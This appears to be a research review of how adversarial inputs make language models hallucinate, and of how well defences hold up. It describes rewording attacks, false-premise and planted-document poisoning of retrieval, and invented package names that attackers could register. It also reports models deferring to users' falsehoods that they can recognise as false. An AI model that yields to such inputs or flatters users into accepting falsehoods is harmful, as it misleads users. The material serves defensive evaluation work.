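For GPT-5-mini on FaithEval, faithful answers fell from 72% to 22%. The software used greedy decoding, so random variation between sampled answers should explain little of the fall. According to the captions, the sample had 100 examples, but every faithfulness score for these models is a multiple of 2%, as it would be with 50. Even with 100, the margin of error on each score is about 8 or 9 points, so the sample is large enough to show the fall but not small differences between models. Sharma and colleagues describe the models as smaller ones without extended reasoning, and leave open whether larger reasoning models fail in the same way.

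FaithEval's false documents complicate the result, because an answer faithful to them is often untrue. In one example, a passage wrongly described a facial tumour disease of Tasmanian devils as non-infectious. MiniMax-M2.1 first repeated this error. After a rewording found by another search method, it correctly called the disease a transmissible cancer, and the attack counted as a success. The other two datasets are better evidence of harm to users, and GPT-5-mini's attack success rates on them were 24% and 25%.

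### How much remains without abstentions

The study also counts an unnecessary abstention as a failure, although TruthfulQA would count it as truthful and repeating a false document is arguably worse. However, some of the replies sounded cautious but included a false claim that the passages did not contain an answer.

Sharma and colleagues had a language model classify the failures. About 23% of the failures SECA caused in the commercial models involved abstaining or hedging. If that share applied to GPT-5-mini on FaithEval, removing those cases would lower the attack success rate from 70% to about 54%. The share was 56% for the local version of SECA, which they used on open models. If that share applied to Llama 3.1 8B, one of the open models, the attack success rate on FaithEval would drop from 61% to about 26%.

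The difference is large because the local search looked for rewordings that made abstention more likely, while the search on commercial models used a judge's hallucination score. The adjusted figures are only estimates, since the published shares combine all three datasets and one answer can have several kinds of fault. They suggest that most of the effect on GPT-5-mini is real, but that the local attacks often made models unnecessarily cautious instead of making them invent answers.

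The judge adds some uncertainty. The researchers compared its labels with those of two people on 150 examples, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.80 and 0.86 for whether an answer was a hallucination, but 0.68 and 0.64 for whether two questions were equivalent. The two people agreed with each other about equally well, at 0.79 for hallucination and 0.63 for equivalence, so equivalence is hard for people to judge too.

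In a passage from one of the paper's examples, officials first blamed one geological fault for an earthquake and later another, while a separate institute blamed an unknown fault. The original question was which cause was suspected initially. When the question was reworded to ask for the leading theory, the model abstained. The judge counted the two questions as equivalent, but the reworded one is ambiguous, so abstaining seems reasonable.

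### False claims in the question

A user can also state something false and then ask a question about it, perhaps because they misremember. The usual test is whether the model corrects the claim, which is stricter than requiring it to say nothing false. If a user gives the wrong location for the Sistine Chapel and asks who designed it, a model that correctly names the architect without mentioning the location says nothing false but still fails the test.

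*Battling Misinformation* (Sakib, Das and Ahmed, 2025) varied how confidently the user stated a false claim. The table shows how often eight small open models failed to correct it.

| Model | Stated as common knowledge | Stated as an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 4.8% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23.0% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34.4% | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2 16B | 47.8% | 39.2% |
| Phi 3 3.8B | 52.6% | 91.9% |
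| LLaVA 7B | 66.5% | 49.3% |
| MistralLite 7B | 69.9% | 62.7% |
| Falcon 7B | 73.7% | 64.1% |

Six models resisted misinformation better when the user sounded less sure, which fits the idea that they tend to agree with the user. LLaMA 3.1 and Phi 3 did worse, and worse still when the user presented the claim as a guess. Sakib and colleagues suggest that these two models detect blatant misinformation but miss subtler forms. They may also treat a claim as needing less correction when the user has already expressed doubt.

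Some of the most successful attacks used claims that are barely false. One claim placed the Sistine Chapel in Rome rather than Vatican City, which Rome surrounds. Another called the Amazon the world's longest river, which some geographers believe it is. All eight models failed to correct the first claim and seven failed to correct the second, but neither failure would do much harm.

*AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) uses false claims from subjects where mistakes could be more serious. It contains 200 questions on health and 100 each on finance and law, all of which state the false claim as common knowledge. A judge model decided whether a reader of the answer would realise that the claim was false, and it agreed with people on 90% to 95% of a sample.

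GPT-5 scored highest, at 90.2%, while Qwen3-Next-80B scored 73.3%. Many of Qwen's failures were empty or unusable replies. When the researchers dropped every question on which any model had produced such a reply, Qwen led with 94.7% and GPT-5 scored 91.4%. Judging by the percentages, only about 225 of the 400 questions remained. The unusable replies were often on sensitive subjects, such as police powers and pregnancy, so the smaller set probably isn't representative. The full results are more relevant to a user who needs an answer.

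Some questions had little to do with the false claim that preceded them. For example, one claim concerned a measure of solvency, but the question asked about the debt-to-equity ratio. All six models failed, perhaps because they only answered the question.

Szelestey and colleagues also checked whether a false claim made the rest of a long answer less accurate. Qwen3-30B averaged 7.70 correct facts per answer with the false claim and 7.65 without it. With the claim, health answers had 0.80 fewer correct facts and law answers had 0.97 more, but the overall effect was not significant. Going along with one falsehood therefore didn't noticeably make this model invent others.

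### Invented details in medical cases

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested models on 300 short patient descriptions, each containing one fabricated laboratory test, physical sign or disease. Doctors checked the descriptions. An answer counted as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the fabricated detail. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives "serum neurostatin", a test that doesn't exist, as an example.

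Across six models and all the settings tested, hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82%. Adding a short caution lowered the average from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference. We would expect this if elaborating on the invented detail is already the model's most probable response, since greedy decoding then chooses it every time.

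The warning is easy to add and clearly helped, but even GPT-4o elaborated on almost a quarter of the invented details. A warning could also make a model doubt real but unfamiliar tests. To measure this effect, researchers would need matching cases in which the unusual detail is real.

These rates don't measure how dangerous the answers were. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) makes this point about orthodontics, using a test of 100 questions, 45 of which name something that doesn't exist. The test sorts errors by their possible consequences. An ordinary hallucination rate counts an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol equally, even though they could lead a clinician to do very different things.

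### Falsehoods the model can recognise

A model may accept a false claim because it doesn't know better. Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, designed a test called HAUNT to separate ignorance from agreement. It has three steps:

1. The model writes two true and two false statements about a film or novel.
2. It judges whether each statement is true, without seeing the original labels.
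3. In a new conversation, a user repeats the model's own false statements as if they were true.

The researchers used 1,000 films and 1,000 novels. In the second step, the five commercial models confirmed 92% to 99% of their original labels for films, excluding "I don't know" answers, so they could usually tell their own inventions from the real plot. In the third step, Claude resisted well, GPT and Grok moderately, and Gemini and DeepSeek poorly. The published version by Dutta, Dutta and colleagues (2026) adds six open models, which did significantly worse.

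The method needs no human answer key, and researchers can generate new statements for each test. But two judgements can match and both be wrong. If a model is wrong about whether a character dies, it may write the false claim as a true statement and later confirm it.

A simpler experiment from the same study shows how much persistence can matter. In conversations about 1,000 films, the user asked about a scene that mentions Hitler. Only about 12% of the films contain such a reference. On average, twelve models confirmed that there was one in 41% of the films, and the total rose to 53% after the user asked again.

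The two Claude models stayed below 10% even after the second question. That is less than the true rate, so they must have missed or denied some real references. The measure does not penalize these errors, so a model that denied everything would appear perfectly robust.

Hints that are true but misleading also reduce accuracy, by 25% on average in *TruthTrap*. Fact-checking the user's message would not catch them. For the question about Australia's capital, one such hint might be that Sydney is the country's largest city.

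### Altered and planted documents

A model that answers from its source documents, as developers usually want, can fail when an adversary has changed those documents. GPT-4 passed the *ReEval* test by following altered passages, which is also what an attacker who had planted those passages would have wanted.

In practice, an attacker seldom controls the model's input directly. Sharma and colleagues describe earlier work on poisoned collections, including an attack called PoisonedRAG, in which the adversary adds malicious documents to the collection that a system searches. The planted page has to appear among the search results, and the model then has to believe it:

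chance of success = (chance that the search finds the page) × (chance that the model follows it)

In ClashEval, GPT-4o followed a wrong document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%, which gives rough values for the last term. If the search found the planted page 90% of the time, the attack would succeed on about 55% of questions with GPT-4o and 28% with Claude Opus. The real figures could be higher, because an attacker can write a convincing page, or lower, because a search usually returns other pages that contradict it.

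Other attacks target the search. Small changes to documents, such as typos, can make it harder for a system to find the right passage. The model may then fail even though nobody has given it false information.

Fabricated evidence can also enter through other software. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* describes how an attacker could insert invented clinical findings through a compromised plug-in or retrieval system without the patient noticing. The patient would see only the answer, whereas users in the clinical study by Omar and colleagues would see the invented detail in their own question.

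Resistance to planted documents can conflict with resistance to rewording. In Sharma and colleagues' FaithEval test, a robust model is one that keeps repeating a false document however the user words the question, whereas in a test with a poisoned collection, it is one that rejects the same document. A high score on one test may therefore predict a low score on the other, unless the model reports what the document states and also points out that it is wrong.

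### Instructions to mislead

The most direct attack is to tell the model to give a false answer, and models often comply. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* asked seven models to generate medical disinformation and found "substantial vulnerability across all tested models", including DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of GPT-4o. In experiments by Long and colleagues on internal states, two small models also often gave wrong answers when told to.

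However, compliance alone is a poor measure of harm. HAUNT depends on compliance, since each of the five commercial models had to write 2,000 false statements about films. The researchers had asked for these statements, so nobody was deceived. Liang and colleagues call this kind of attack trivial because the model is following its instructions rather than failing to answer a question.

That argument holds only when the person who gives the instruction also reads the answer. A company that builds a chatbot can hide instructions from its users, and a request for disinformation may produce an article that someone publishes. In these cases, it makes no difference to the reader whether the model could have answered truthfully. A useful test would therefore record who gave the instruction, who could see it, and how often the model complied.

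### Do induced and ordinary hallucinations have the same cause?

Yao and colleagues argue that hallucinations are "another view of adversarial examples". The term "adversarial examples" comes from image recognition, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify a picture. They see hallucination as a basic property of language models, not just a result of bad or missing training data.

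Their mathematical argument concerns attention. In simplified form, an attention block's output is a weighted average:

o = Σ Aⱼ · W eⱼ, where the weights Aⱼ add up to 1

Here eⱼ is the list of numbers that represents input token j, and W is a matrix learned in training. Replacing every eⱼ with eₜ, the numbers for some target token, makes every term in the average W eₜ, so the output is W eₜ whatever the weights are. Yao and colleagues conclude that a suitable change to the input can produce any output. By changing Vicuna's input numbers directly, they could make the model produce 99.86% of the tokens in its vocabulary.

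The proof is correct, but the conclusion goes beyond it. The proof replaces the entire input rather than making a small change, and it covers a single block, not a whole network. The altered numbers also may not correspond to any text a person could type. More importantly, being able to produce any output is not in itself a defect. A calculator can display any number if someone presses the right keys, but that doesn't explain why it would get a sum wrong.

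Models also make errors without an adversary. Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts mistakes about facts that appear only once in the training text, such as a person's birthday. Rewording the question won't help a model recall a fact it never learned. The attacks, by contrast, start from questions that the model answers correctly, so missing knowledge can't be the main reason they work.

*LLM Lies* tested its cut-off on uncertainty using ordinary questions that the model had answered correctly, so the result doesn't establish that attacked inputs affect the model differently from ordinary ones. A better test would compare the model's internal states when it makes the same mistake on its own and under attack.

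The case that ordinary and induced errors share a cause is strongest for rewordings that preserve the meaning. In Kim and colleagues' re-test, most ordinary errors were on questions that the model could answer correctly under another phrasing. SECA finds phrasings that make a model fail questions it usually answers correctly. Both results suggest that a model's ability to retrieve a fact depends on how the question is worded. Attackers search for phrasings that users would only meet by chance, so the attack success rate can be high even when ordinary errors are rare.

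False claims probably exploit a different weakness than reworded questions do. In HAUNT, models accepted statements that they could usually identify as false, which looks more like deference to the user than a failure of recall. Planted documents exploit a model's reliance on its sources, and prompts that tell it to mislead exploit its tendency to follow instructions. Training that makes recall less sensitive to wording might therefore protect a model from SECA but leave it just as likely to accept a false document.

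## How truthfulness methods perform under attack

Researchers developed most methods for reducing hallucination using questions that were not written to cause errors. *The Illusionist's Prompt* tested whether five of these methods still help when an attacker rewords the question.

### Five methods on reworded questions

The researchers had GPT-4o reword questions from TruthfulQA to make them harder to read, less formal and less concrete, while trying to keep their meaning. They then compared answers to the original and reworded questions with each of these methods:

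- TruthX steers the model by editing its activations.
- ICD (induce-then-contrast decoding) subtracts the predictions of a copy trained to hallucinate.
- In multi-agent debate, several models compare and revise their answers over several rounds.
- HonestLLM is a prompt that asks the model to analyse the confusing or unanswerable parts of a question before answering.
- FreshPrompt adds Google Search results to the input.

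The researchers tested TruthX and ICD only on the two open models, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, because both methods need access to a model's internals. They left out fine-tuning because developers of advanced models generally use it already.

GPT-4o also judged the answers. It compared each one with TruthfulQA's reference answers and gave it a hallucination score from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. The table shows the average score for the original questions, then for the reworded ones.

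| Method | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 → 6.09 | 4.23 → 5.52 | 2.94 → 4.78 | 2.45 → 4.13 |
| TruthX | 3.35 → 4.17 | 4.08 → 4.88 | not tested | not tested |
| ICD | 3.20 → 4.59 | 3.82 → 5.86 | not tested | not tested |
| Debate | 3.99 → 6.00 | 4.79 → 5.86 | 2.83 → 4.46 | 2.47 → 3.38 |
| HonestLLM | 3.02 → 3.95 | 2.91 → 4.13 | 1.84 → 3.36 | 2.16 → 3.31 |
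| FreshPrompt | 4.17 → 5.78 | 4.45 → 5.50 | 2.92 → 4.80 | 2.00 → 3.40 |

Rewording the questions raised the score in every case, and the researchers conclude that their attack bypasses all five methods. But a method can still be useful if scores rise under attack, as long as the model does better with it than without it on the same reworded questions. This was true in 13 of the 16 combinations of method and model.

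HonestLLM helped most consistently, lowering the score on reworded questions by 0.8 to 2.1 points. With the HonestLLM prompt, Vicuna did slightly better on reworded questions than it did on the originals without the prompt. The short caution that Omar and colleagues added to clinical questions also reduced errors. TruthX helped both open models, while ICD helped Llama 2 but made Vicuna slightly worse. Debate and search changed the score by about 0.3 points or less, except on Gemini, where they lowered it by about 0.7. That gain is uncertain because Gemini's score without any method was 3.68 when it used nucleus sampling instead of greedy decoding.

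Some of these gains came with worse results on ordinary questions. TruthX lowered the judge's rating of Llama 2's writing from 9.36 to 6.83 out of 10. HonestLLM may have made models abstain more often, but the study doesn't report abstentions separately. It raised Llama 2's score from 3.39 to 4.92 on a second scale, which measures how well the answer follows from the question and on which answers that decline score higher.

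### Problems with the judge and the rewordings

Before the main test, people checked GPT-4o's answers to a sample of questions. They rated 91.67% of its answers to the original questions as factual, compared with 83.33% after rewording for formality, 75.00% for readability and 66.67% for concreteness. These percentages are all multiples of one twelfth, so the sample may have had only 12 questions. If so, the number of factual answers fell from 11 to 10, 9 and 8 respectively, and the test is very weak evidence.

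The main results are stronger. If they cover all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, even the smallest rise in the table is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the judge, GPT-4o, may have overestimated the rises. When two experts scored a sample of answers, rewording raised the hallucination score by 2.10 points for Llama 2 and 2.00 points for GPT-4o mini. With GPT-4o as the judge, the rises were 3.25 and 3.15 points, more than 50% larger.

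Some rewordings also changed the question. The researchers used a neural network to measure how close the reworded questions were in meaning to the originals. The average score was 0.66, compared with 1 for identical questions and 0.07 for random pairs. Unlike SECA, the method didn't require both questions to have the same answer. In one example, "What is the best medicine?" became a question about whether the most effective remedy has yet to be discovered. A sensible answer to the second question could look wrong when compared with the reference answers to the first.

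Making the questions less concrete accounted for most of the effect. In a separate comparison, this change alone gave an average hallucination score of 6.25, compared with 6.65 for all changes together and 3.97 for lower readability alone. Vaguer wording can hide what a question is about, so some models may not have recognised the subject even if they knew the relevant fact.

### Can uncertainty reveal an attack?

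Rewording also raised semantic entropy, which the researchers measured with Llama 2 7B. The model's sampled answers disagreed more, so a check based on disagreement should flag more of the resulting errors, but the researchers did not test such a check on their attack. They argue that semantic entropy can't filter out adversarial questions, because ordinary questions often have high entropy too.

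If hostile questions are rare, a filter based on semantic entropy could block mostly ordinary ones. Semantic entropy could still help flag answers, because an uncertain answer to an ordinary question may be wrong.

The researchers tested a filter that blocks questions with high perplexity, meaning improbable wording. It blocked all the garbled prompts they made with the method from *LLM Lies*, but none of the rewordings. On average, the rewordings had lower perplexity than the original questions (3.25 against 3.88).

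An attacker could also try to make the model confidently wrong. SECA makes one chosen wrong answer more probable, which could lower semantic entropy if that answer dominated the samples. This is an inference, since SECA's results don't include semantic entropy. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which combines disagreement between answers with uncertainty about individual tokens, acknowledges that consistently confident hallucinations are still hard to identify.

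### When the prompt contains an invented name

A method that helps on ordinary prompts can do harm on hostile ones. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) asked eight small open models to recommend software packages in four programming languages. Models sometimes invent a package, and an attacker can then publish malicious code under that name. The hostile prompts told the model to install and use a package that didn't exist.

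The table gives the percentage of recommended packages that didn't exist, averaged over the 32 combinations of model and language. Self-Refine has the model criticise and revise its own answer.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Hostile prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7 | 73.2 |
| Greedy decoding | 25.6 | 74.7 |
| DoLa | 38.0 | 84.9 |
| Retrieval from the package registry | 18.1 | 59.3 |
| Self-Refine | 25.6 | 59.9 |

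DoLa's high average on ordinary prompts comes from two DeepSeek models, on which it worked very badly. On the other six models, it lowered the rate from 29% to 23% on ordinary prompts but raised it from 71% to 85% on hostile ones. Greedy decoding alone gave a rate of 22% on ordinary prompts, so DoLa's improvement there may not have come from contrasting layers.

Djire and colleagues explain that the invented name in the prompt becomes a strong cue, and that decoding methods never check whether the package exists. Context-aware decoding can similarly amplify a false answer when it is given a false document. Retrieval and Self-Refine kept an advantage of about 13 points under attack, though most of the packages they produced still didn't exist. On ordinary JavaScript prompts, retrieval raised the rate of nonexistent packages by 12.7 points on average.

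This test used a genuine registry. If an attacker had already registered the invented name, retrieval could have found it there and made the recommendation look sound.

### A defence that combines three signals

Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, built a defence specifically for hostile input. It combines three versions of Llama 3 8B:

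- The entropy version rejects a question if the model is too uncertain about the first token of its answer.
- The uncertainty version learns to state whether it is sure of its answer, much as in R-Tuning.
- The geometric version removes the strongest direction of variation from the model's internal representation of the input, to make the representation less sensitive to small changes in wording.

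A small network takes 31 features as input, such as entropy and the model's stated certainty, and selects which version to use. The researchers tested it on fact-checking (FEVER), questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA), common sense (CSQA) and social situations (SIQA). The attacks introduced typos, look-alike characters and synonyms.

The published accuracy under attack is 80% to 94%, but it leaves out every question the system refused. Multiplying it by the share of questions answered gives the percentage of all questions that received a right answer:

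| Dataset | Ordinary: no defence | Ordinary: hybrid | Attacked: no defence | Attacked: geometric version alone | Attacked: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 52 | 82 | 24 | 76 | 17 |
| HotpotQA | 44 | 69 | 51 | 76 | 8 |
| CSQA | 68 | 89 | 48 | 71 | 12 |
| SIQA | 53 | 91 | 41 | 76 | 3 |

On ordinary questions, the hybrid refused 14% of FEVER and 22% of HotpotQA but less than 1% of the other two sets, and it gave many more right answers than the undefended model. Under attack, it refused 81% to 97% of questions, so it gave few wrong answers but also fewer right ones than the undefended model. Refusing may be the best response to a deliberate attack, but it could also deny answers to ordinary users who make typos or choose unusual synonyms. The geometric version never refused and gave far more right answers under attack, though also more wrong ones.

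These figures are approximate because the published rates are slightly inconsistent. On two datasets, the refusal rate and the attack success rate add up to slightly more than 100%, although a refused question can't also produce a wrong answer. For tests on unfamiliar subjects, the paper lists the refusal rates on ordinary questions only as "TBC", so the size of that drawback is unknown.

The results also suggest a limit to using entropy, since the most damaging attack was not the one that raised it most. TextFooler, which swaps in synonyms, raised entropy by 0.55 on average and left the undefended model with 35% accuracy on FEVER. TextBugger, which also swaps in look-alike characters, raised entropy by only 0.30 but cut accuracy to 2%. Abouzaid and colleagues used the same attack toolkit to build and test their defence, and left attacks designed to fool the whole system to future work.

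### Training on irrelevant and false passages

Developers can also prepare a model for bad documents by including them in its training. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, fine-tuned Llama 2 13B to answer questions correctly whatever passage came with them. Each passage was equally likely to be the top search result, a low-ranked result or a passage for a different question. For Natural Questions, 1,000 examples were enough to make the model robust to irrelevant passages.

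Training on the mixture raised average accuracy over training only on top results by 3.2 points when the test passage was random and by 0.2 points when it was the top result. Resistance to irrelevant passages therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy with useful ones. Yoran and colleagues also tried a filter that removed a passage unless an entailment model classified it as supporting the answer. The filter prevented most of the harm from bad passages, but it also removed useful ones.

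A false passage is harder to ignore than an irrelevant one because it offers an answer. Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, prepared four versions of each training question. One has only a passage with the right answer. The others add a related passage without the answer, an irrelevant passage or a false one. The method, RAAT, trains mainly on whichever version the model currently handles worst:

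loss = L_max + w · (L_max − L_min)²

L_max and L_min are the model's highest and lowest losses on the four versions, and w sets how strongly training penalises the gap between them. RAAT also trains the model to classify the kind of passage added. Fang and colleagues report that RAAT improved Llama 2 7B's accuracy with all three kinds of bad passage. But every version includes a good passage, so the method doesn't prepare the model for a search in which the attacker controls all the results.

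RAAT may also lower accuracy on ordinary questions in newer models. In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) compared it with simply training on a randomly chosen search result. On four sets of questions with ordinary search results, Llama 2 7B scored 40.6% with RAAT and 41.1% with random results, while Llama 3 8B scored 44.3% with RAAT and 48.3% with random results. They conclude that stronger models need less elaborate training. They didn't include planted falsehoods in the test, so the results don't show whether RAAT's extra resistance to them is worth the four-point loss in Llama 3 8B.

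Other defences act on the search or on how the system combines the search results. *RAGuard* (2026) trains the search model to rank a poisoned copy of a passage below the original, but warns that the model may partly memorise the training questions and be less reliable on new ones. RobustRAG chooses the answer by a vote among the retrieved documents. According to *ReliabilityRAG* (2025), it performs poorly when there is no attack. This is probably because often only one or two of the documents contain the answer, so the others can outvote them. *ReliabilityRAG* also takes account of each document's reliability, and guarantees robustness if the attacker corrupts only a limited number of documents and certain assumptions hold.

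### Where each family of methods is vulnerable

Some tests now combine several kinds of hostile input. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) adds false premises, mistaken beliefs and distracting sentences to 3,610 questions. Different models write the training and test versions, so a system can't pass just by recognising one model's style. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) pairs adversarial health documents with questions that contain false assumptions.

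In the table below, the third column is inference from how the methods work, and the last column describes measurements.

| Family | Signal it relies on | Input change that could corrupt the signal (inference) | Tested? (measurement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Retrieved documents | A planted page, or wording that makes the search miss the right page | Yes, for false documents, as in ClashEval, and for FreshPrompt on reworded questions |
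| Decoding | The difference between two predictions | A false name or document that shifts one prediction more than the other | Yes, for ICD on reworded questions, DoLa with invented packages and context-aware decoding with altered documents |
| Steering | A direction learned from labelled examples | Wording or instructions unlike those examples | Partly, for TruthX on reworded questions and for other methods under malicious instructions |
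| Training | Patterns in the training examples | A new kind of attack, or search results that are all false | Partly, for irrelevant and false passages, but *The Illusionist's Prompt* left out fine-tuning |
| Later checks | Agreement between answers, or the model's uncertainty | An input that produces the same confident error every time | Partly, for debate on reworded questions and entropy under typos and synonyms, but not for attacks designed to keep semantic entropy low |

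A result measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next. In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) had successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen models choose between a correct answer and a hallucinated one. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 did worse than the versions before and after it, although it had become better at resisting jailbreaks. Developers therefore need to repeat hallucination tests after each update, even if the model's jailbreak score has improved.
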